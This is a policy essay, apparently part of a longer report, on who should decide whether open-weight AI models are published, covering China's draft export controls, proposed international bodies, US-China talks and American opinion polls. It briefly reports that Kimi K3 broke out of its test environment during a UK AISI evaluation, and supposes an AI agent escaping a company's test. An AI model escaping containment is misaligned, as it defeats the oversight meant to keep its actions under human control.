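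Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot and Tencent reduced the offensive cyber skills of their latest models before releasing them. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It is unclear when a general-purpose model would fall under that ban, so a cautious developer has reason to remove those skills. But the companies also had other motives. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 in August, before the draft existed.

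Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. This might be a sign of official pressure, but Alibaba could have made the same choice without the draft, since it had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed, reportedly for commercial reasons.

### A release authority or an export regime?

These rules formally cover only exports, so they do not stop a company from sharing weights within China. But uploading weights for anyone to download is also an export, so a licence to export an open model's weights is in practice a licence to publish them.

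That authority is stronger for some models than for others. If the draft becomes final, the government could forbid the release of models in the banned groups. For the leading general-purpose models, an automatic licence would notify the government of a release but give it little power to refuse. This is milder than Chen's proposal, which would put frontier models through a security assessment. In its answers to journalists, which IT Home (2026) reprinted, the ministry does not mention any safety test that a developer must pass to get an automatic licence.

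The ministries could turn notice into prior approval just by removing open releases from the cases that qualify for automatic licences. Every restricted model would then need a real decision. A quicker route is for the Commerce Ministry to use Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, which lets it temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology that is not in the Catalogue if the State Council (China's cabinet) agrees, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. With registration in force, the ministry may know about a release early enough to do this.

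Washington's directive on Fable 5 cut off hosted access. The Chinese draft doesn't restrict hosted access and applies to the weights before they leave the country, which is better timing for open models. Its weakness as a safety check is that the main thresholds measure size and success, so a small model that was good at designing pathogens might fall below all of them.

### What it means for governments and users abroad

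Whatever Beijing decides, Singapore's programme can keep using its copy of Qwen, and an Indian company can keep running DeepSeek on its own machines. But both depend on China for new versions, so their models would gradually fall behind if Beijing stopped open releases. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes uncertainty among Indian businesses about future releases and commercial use. Manufacturers that build Chinese models into their products could have trouble with updates sooner, because lawyers disagree about whether each update sent abroad counts as a new export.

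The draft exempts hosted access, but this would be a less secure substitute. A government that relies on a Chinese open model should keep its own verified copy and employ people who can maintain it. It could then switch to another developer's model without an emergency.

Beijing could also favour some countries over others. The ministry has promised easier technology exports among members of its new World AI Cooperation Organization. Easier exports would make little difference to a public release, which is available to everyone, but they could matter a great deal if China began supplying its best models through private licences.

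The draft gives foreign governments that fear a Chinese release no notice of a registration and no way to object. These governments may know things about a model that Beijing does not. During a UK AISI test, Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment but did not try to enter other organisations' systems. A finding like that could help the Commerce Ministry judge the next Kimi model, but only if British officials passed it on and the ministry had a reason to consider safety before issuing the licence.

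## Could an international body decide on releases?

When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, people almost anywhere could download it, but only the Chinese government could have stopped the release. An American or French release would likewise affect people who had no part in the decision. An international body could give other countries a say, or at least hold every developer to the same rules.

### Why one permissive country matters

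*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that national rules may not manage AI's risks even inside the country that adopts them, because people there can use foreign products and suffer attacks that begin abroad. Open weights make this worse, because a model that one country forbids developers to release works just as well there if a developer publishes it somewhere else.

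Suppose developers in ten countries each have a similar dangerous model, and each government has a 10% chance of wrongly allowing its release. If the governments judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, whoever most underestimates the harm is likely to act.

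With only two countries, the chance falls to 19%. An agreement between China and the United States would cover the developers of the best open models, but it would cover less of the field as developers elsewhere caught up.

### Four kinds of institution

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, describe four institutions that governments could create or build from existing ones. The last column of the table shows how each could apply to open weights.

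| Institution | Precedents | Main task | Possible use in a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate science panel | Build scientific agreement on risks and benefits | Evidence for whoever decides |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The bodies that set standards for aviation and against money laundering | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | A common test for national authorities to apply before publication |
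| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Give more countries access to advanced AI | An alternative for users when a release is refused |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Do safety research on a large scale | Better tests, and perhaps safeguards that are harder to remove |

Ho and colleagues do not discuss whether developers should publish their weights. They say only that the Collaborative would need to restrict the movement of its own models' weights. One function they list, monitoring compliance, is close to release authority because it could include issuing "certifications / licenses", but they do not say whether a developer would need a licence before publishing.

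### Advice and shared science

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, an approach Ho and colleagues had recommended borrowing from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The AI panel therefore cannot tell a government to block a release, and a yearly report would also come too late for most individual decisions.

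The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can discuss open weights there but cannot make binding decisions. If anything, the UN has leaned towards openness. Its 2024 Global Digital Compact counts open AI models among "digital public goods", alongside open-source software and open data.

The International AI Safety Report, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats open weights more directly. Its second edition, from February 2026, says that open weights benefit researchers and people with fewer resources, but that a release can't be reversed, safeguards can be removed and misuse is hard to trace. The report summarises the evidence and leaves policy decisions, including who should decide on releases, to governments.

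Joint scientific work could still make a later agreement possible. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Beijing would find it harder to dismiss these concerns if Chinese scientists had helped write them down.

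### Standards that national regulators apply

In 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would check whether each country's regulation meets an agreed standard. Other countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might stop selling them AI chips.

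Existing bodies work somewhat like this. The Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' rules against money laundering, and banks treat the countries on its lists with caution. Ho and colleagues note that many governments outside the task force follow its standards because they see them as in their own interest, and that countries close their airspace to flights from places that the international aviation body hasn't certified.

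Under Trager's plan, national authorities would still decide on each release. In the case of Kimi K3, for example, the international body would check whether Chinese law required a proper test before Moonshot published the model, but would not judge the model itself. If the standard demanded a government-checked test of every highly capable open model, neither China nor the United States would pass today. China's draft export rules would give most such models an automatic licence without a safety test, and the American framework exempts open models. Other countries would then have to punish the two largest AI powers, including the United States, which designs most of the world's AI chips.

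The penalties also don't suit open weights well, because free downloads don't pass through customs. Import bans would affect companies that build the model into products, and chip controls would make the developer's next model more expensive. Neither would do much to stop an attacker who already has the weights.

### Direct control of training

Some researchers want an international body with the power to forbid the training of dangerous models in the first place. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty that would limit the computing anyone may use to train a model. The paper also reports that in 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

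MIRI's governance team has written a more detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The ban would have prohibited training both DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

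No article in the draft governs the publication of weights. Its commentary says that, for models whose weights are already public, "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". The coalition would instead ban further training of older models above 10²³ operations. That limit is far too high to stop people from removing a model's safeguards. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a single Nvidia H100 chip would take about 117 days to reach even 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring starts. Renting the chip for that long at $2 an hour would cost about $5,600, while removing a model's safeguards can cost less than $200.

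The gap makes sense because the draft aims to ensure that nobody trains a model too dangerous to publish. But a developer with permission to train a model just below the limit could upload the weights without asking anyone. The coalition's technical staff could demand a copy of the finished model and test it for dangerous abilities, so they would have much of the evidence needed to decide whether it should be released. They would lack only the power to decide, which a single extra article could give them.

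The draft is out of proportion to the problem of deciding on releases, though. It would end the training of leading closed models as well as open ones, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues accept these limits because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone worried mainly about cyberattacks with open models has much less reason to accept them. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

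### Why weights are harder to inspect than plutonium

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors compare how much nuclear material enters a site, how much leaves and how much remains, and investigate if some is missing. They also use more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy can be easy to carry. Kimi K3 fits on a portable drive. An inspector who found a developer's files intact could not confirm that nobody else had them. Any physical inspection would therefore have to come earlier and check the chips and electricity that a large training run needs. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of H100 chips would take to reach the training limit they propose and how hard the clusters would be to find.

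| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

The largest sites are the easiest to find, but they could break the limit within hours, so inspectors would have to monitor them continuously. The limit would also need to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years.

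An international body that controlled only training could not block open models while allowing closed ones. A developer trains a model in much the same way whether it plans to publish the weights or host the model, and may not decide until afterwards. Stopping the training run would prevent both hosting and publication. To allow hosted access but forbid publication, the body would have to examine the model after training, while the developer still kept the weights secure.

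The history of nuclear weapons suggests that an international body could struggle to stop releases in countries that choose to allow them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and all three built them. North Korea joined, then withdrew and tested a bomb. Many people still consider the treaty a success because so few countries have nuclear weapons. A similar record would be a failure for limits on open weights, because one developer that publishes a model makes it available to everyone, whereas a country that builds a bomb normally keeps it.

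The IAEA also has less authority than people who invoke it sometimes assume. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. The IAEA checks whether countries are keeping their promises and can report violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

### A more modest model from chemistry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be a better guide, because chemicals, like AI models, have many ordinary uses. Its members ban chemical weapons but allow a chemical industry. They keep lists of dangerous substances, a national authority in each country collects declarations from companies, and international inspectors check their accuracy. The OPCW does not approve each new chemical before a company sells it.

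Governments could agree on a short list of unacceptable model abilities, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. National authorities would test models for these abilities before release, and international inspectors would check a sample of the tests. The international body would need far fewer staff than one that reviewed every model, and governments could keep their own rules on everything else.

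Özcan and colleagues cite the OPCW's scientific advisory board as an example for AI. The board has 25 members and can only advise, so governments decide what to do about its findings. A similar board for AI could recommend changes to the list and warn when a test had become outdated.

The weak point of an international body is its speed. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a nerve agent that was not on the OPCW's lists. OPCW members agreed to add Novichoks in November 2019, 20 months later. The attack was still illegal, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, listed or not. A rule on releasing weights could not rely on purpose in this way, because a developer that publishes weights usually has no harmful purpose, and the people who will misuse them have not yet downloaded them.

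### What existed by December 2026

The newest international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is Chinese-led. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it, with headquarters in Shanghai (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States is not among the founders, which Arab48 says include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

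*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises the agreement to create the organization (WAICO), which is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The summary doesn't mention any power to approve, delay or forbid a release. WAICO's broad aims could later support common standards for open models, but China, its leading member, has many reasons to keep Chinese models spreading.

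The United States and China have a separate dialogue. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. The two sides did agree to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.

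The planned US-China AI channel is for notifying each other of serious incidents, not for deciding on releases, and it is not yet clear how it will work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

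The channel would suit hosted models better than open ones. If an AI agent escapes from a company's test, the company can notice and tell its government. If someone in a third country attacks a hospital with a modified copy of an open model, Washington and Beijing may not know which model the attacker used. But the channel could be useful before a release. If British or American testers found something alarming in a Chinese model, Washington could warn Beijing before Moonshot or DeepSeek published the next version.

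A more promising possibility is that the United States and China cooperate on testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. He did not mention open weights, but Scher and colleagues suggest, as a first step that could be taken immediately, that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and for testing models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two governments could agree on such a test without founding an organisation, and it would cover the developers of the best open models. It would restrain those developers only if each government required its own companies to pass.

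### Who would hold a veto

Great powers rarely join a body that can overrule them. Scher and colleagues accept this, and in their proposed coalition only the United States and China would initially sit on the executive council, each with a veto over the coalition's technical staff. A French developer would need permission from both countries for a large training run, but France would have no vote. The two countries could also amend the agreement for all members.

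Vetoes would weaken inspection as well. Under the draft, the whole council must agree to inspect a suspicious site, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still rely on its own spies. Under the OPCW's treaty, by contrast, any member can request an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. But no member is known to have requested one, perhaps because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

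The effect of a veto would depend on whether releases were allowed by default. If the council had to agree to forbid a release, China could protect Moonshot and the United States could protect Meta, so the council would stop almost nothing that either country wanted to publish. If it had to agree to permit one, each country could block the other's models and cite safety as the reason. That second rule would give Chinese officials good grounds to distrust American proposals to limit AI capabilities. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally" see such proposals "as being a trap".

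Giving more countries a veto over approval would also reverse the earlier calculation. If ten governments all had to approve a harmless and useful model, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would block it. Majority voting reduces both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, but the US and China would have to accept that they could be outvoted.

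### Access for poorer countries

A country without a leading AI company can object that restrictions on open weights protect other countries' companies to its disadvantage. Its universities and businesses may be unable to afford hosted access, and the best hosted models may work badly in its languages. A foreign government can also easily interfere with hosted access, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. The American directive on Fable 5, for example, applied to all foreign nationals.

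The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn a similar complaint. Most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, and many of them believe the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. An agreement that let American and Chinese companies keep powerful closed models while nobody could publish open ones would start with the same imbalance.

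Poorer countries have reasons to want some restrictions too. A hospital with old software and no security staff is an easy target for an attacker with an open model. And a government with no AI company to protect may judge a release more impartially than the US or Chinese government would. Guterres made a broader case for including such countries when he spoke in Shanghai the day after the signing. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

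The Collaborative that Ho and colleagues describe could make a refusal easier to accept. It would buy or build advanced models for countries that companies serve badly, price access fairly and adapt the models to local needs. It could admit only countries that accept the safety rules. The IAEA runs a small-scale version of this bargain in Kazakhstan, where it keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for members whose normal supply fails.

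A model reserve would be harder to run. If the Collaborative gave members the weights, any member could leak them and undo the refusal to release them publicly. If it offered only hosted access, members would depend on the country hosting the servers and the few companies able to supply a leading model. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would help much where people lack computing power, reliable internet or training. China has promised poorer countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Graduates would know how to adapt an open model but would still need someone to publish one.

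## Whom does the public want to decide?

Giving every country a say, as Guterres proposed, would not show what people in those countries want. The most detailed evidence comes from American polls. Pollsters often ask about regulation and testing, but rarely about who should decide whether to publish a model's weights, and support for regulation or testing does not show whom people want to make that decision. A person might want the government to regulate AI in hiring but have no opinion on open weights. Another might want experts to test every powerful model before release but leave the final choice to the developer.

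### A poll on open release

In September 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,118 American voters about open-sourcing powerful AI models. Its client was the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that, according to TIME, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed the practice and 23% supported it, leaving 30% who did neither. The institute avoided the word "weights" because it expected most people not to know it, and accepted that this would make the question slightly less precise.

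The poll predates DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, so these voters had less reason to consider whether limits on American releases would leave Chinese developers as the main source of open models. It also measured whether voters approved of open-sourcing, not who they thought should control it. A voter who dislikes open-sourcing might want the government to forbid it, or might only hope that companies choose not to do it.

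The institute's later polls provide little more evidence about open release. TIME wrote that the institute's June 2024 poll suggested voters may be sceptical of open-source AI, but gave no figure. In a January 2025 question on export controls, the AI Policy Institute (2025) told respondents that critics thought such controls would threaten open-source models. None of the 35 questions in the institute's June 2026 *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) is about open weights.

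### Regulation and testing before release

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults, and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

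Testing before release is popular too. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked them to choose between required review for companies and voluntary review, like that in the framework the White House finished in August. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%, though only 50% of those under 35 chose it.

An earlier poll by the institute asked about something closer to prior approval. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% of 1,228 respondents in January 2025 backed a package in which companies must adopt safety measures and a government board must approve advanced models before deployment. Only 7% preferred no regulation, and 20% were unsure. But respondents could not choose the safety measures without the board, so the poll does not measure support for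 the board alone.

### Who should have the last word?

Several pollsters have asked Americans whom they would put in charge of AI more generally. In June 2026, while the Fable 5 directive was in force, the polling company Verasight asked about disputes between the government and AI companies for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND asked whom people would trust to run advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Fox News published a fourth poll in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

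| Poll | Sample | Question in brief | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, not sure 35%, companies 16% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 adults, March–April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | None of the above, then multinational and public-private partnerships |
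| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific organisations, then national regulators |
| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI? | Technology industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |

Verasight also found that 80% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk". Of these results, this one comes closest to showing support for a veto over releases, but the question assumes that somebody has already established the risk, which is most of the difficulty with open weights. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the disputed model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic. The other 56% said they did not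 know enough about the situation.

Americans may not always prefer the government to companies. In a February 2026 poll about military and surveillance uses of AI, 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict such uses, and 29% said companies must give the military full access, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. People may side with whoever wants to stop something dangerous, which would explain both polls. If so, they might accept several parties each having a veto over a release more readily than one party deciding alone, but neither pollster tested that.

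The question from Sargent and colleagues fits open weights badly because it assumes that one organisation will operate the model, when anyone with a copy of the published weights can do so. The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some people who chose it may have distrusted every institution on the list. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, while those more worried about Chinese leadership leaned towards the US government or private firms.

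Companies came fourth in the Bryson Gillette survey, behind independent scientific organisations, but first among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do. Trust in companies was also low in a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats in that poll trusted companies to give safety enough priority. This is compatible with the 54% in the Fox News poll, since people can hold a company responsible for a danger without trusting it to judge that danger.

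When Gallup asked who should write safety rules for AI and allowed more than one answer, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and only 16% chose letting each company write its own. A larger majority, 72%, wanted independent experts to test systems before release. Many Americans evidently want experts to do the tests and governments and companies to write the rules. How they would divide the decision to publish weights is still unclear.

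### How wording moves the answers

Supporters and critics of open weights can describe the same fact differently. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) published a letter that defines open-weight models as models "that anyone can download" and presents them as a way to give Americans more control over their technology. In 2023 Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, spoke of powerful models spreading "to anyone who can get their hands on them". TIME described open-source AI as the release of source code, which would leave out the weights.

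Public support for open release probably depends on how pollsters describe it. They could ask whether companies should be free to share AI models openly so that anyone can study and improve them, or whether companies should be free to publish models that anyone can download and modify, including by removing the safeguards. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second would probably get less support. Pollsters could measure the difference by giving each version to a random half of the sample, but none of the polls described here did this for open weights.

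Similar experiments on other AI questions have had mixed results. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. When the question attributed the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders, support fell to 64% overall and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. In a 2018 experiment reported in GovAI's *Appendix C*, replacing "AI" with "robots" made no difference to whether people wanted the technology carefully managed.

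Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters twice about banning new data centres in their community. The ban got 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. A poll that offered only a ban on open models or complete freedom to publish them would presumably exaggerate support for the ban in the same way. To avoid this, the poll would need to include intermediate choices, such as a test before release or access for vetted researchers.

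Pollsters can also choose whether to mention China. America's New Majority Project found that support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33% after people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. But Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters still preferred stricter regulation when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. A question about open weights would be a harder test of that preference, because the best open models are already Chinese and would remain available if American releases were limited.

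Sponsors influence poll results mainly through their choice of questions. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between "no regulation", with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity, and rules that would prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons, and 78% chose the rules. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, asked about laws that could criminalise criticism of officials, and 72% were concerned. The same people can hold both views. The AI Policy Institute publishes its full wording and often includes the strongest objection to a proposal, so readers can judge its questions.

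### People with no opinion

Many more people are unsure who should control AI than whether the government should do more. In a February–March 2026 survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), only 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little or too much, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

A pollster can hide this uncertainty by leaving out a "not sure" option. The Verasight question on publishing safety results offered only four degrees of support and opposition, and the answers add up to 100%. People without a view had to pick a side or skip the question, which probably contributed to the 89% in favour. Because even the term "open weights" is unfamiliar, the number of undecided people in a poll on the subject may be as informative as the majority view.

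### When people learn before they answer

The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland ran a deliberative survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, in which respondents assessed arguments for and against proposals before giving their opinion. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, along with a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

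AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and later used one of them, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude models. The same year Meta held a forum with Stanford University where people from four countries discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with users.

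The Anthropic exercise changed a decision, but a fairly small and reversible one. Anthropic and Meta both asked participants how a chatbot should behave, not whether to publish a model's weights. Meta could have asked about publishing weights, since it was already releasing Llama's when it held its forum.

An exercise on open weights would need to give participants evidence about attacks, what equivalent models already let people do, and who loses if a company withholds a useful model. It is hard to predict how this evidence would change their views. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who knew more about AI's abilities gave more weight to the risks and were more likely to want strong regulation. But those who called themselves experts or used AI often were more open to leaving decisions to companies. Learning about AI may also affect people differently from already working with it.

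### What can public opinion settle?

Public opinion cannot establish whether a particular model is dangerous. Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Although 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, respondents on average judged only 48% of 12 statements about AI correctly. Daily users were much more confident but scored only 49%. Even if the public were well informed, finding out whether fine-tuning would let GLM-5.3 design a pathogen would require testing the model.

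Public opinion should count for more when the facts are known and the choice is about how much risk to accept. Suppose a release would bring society $1 billion in benefits but carry a 1% chance of an attack causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm equals the benefit. Some people would accept that risk, while others would give up a great deal to avoid a catastrophe. A biologist can help estimate the chance of an attack, but has no special authority to decide whether everyone else should bear that risk.

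A critic could reply that people who misunderstand the danger cannot sensibly accept or refuse it. That is a good reason to have the public deliberate, and to ask them about a general limit on risk instead of holding a vote on each model. It is a weaker reason to leave the choice to experts, who may understand the danger perfectly and still value safety or openness differently from the public. Americans seem to want both science and public values to count. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults how future debate about AI policy should be divided, and on average they gave 57% to science and 42% to the public's values.

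Public opinion also affects whether people will accept an authority's decisions. Sargent and colleagues argue that the public may resist even a technically sound system if it distrusts the institution in charge. A developer that has to withhold a profitable model, or a hospital that suffers an attack after an approved release, has more reason to accept the outcome if the body that decided had a public mandate. But support for oversight in general does not give any particular body that mandate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in November 2026. This gives the new Congress a reason to take up AI bills, but it does not show what voters want done about open weights.

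A mandate also covers only the people who gave it, and this is a bigger problem for open weights than it was for Florida's local vote on modified mosquitoes. A majority of Americans could accept the risk of an open release for their own country, but the release might first harm a clinic in Indonesia. People there may also want someone else to decide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asians are consistently the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.
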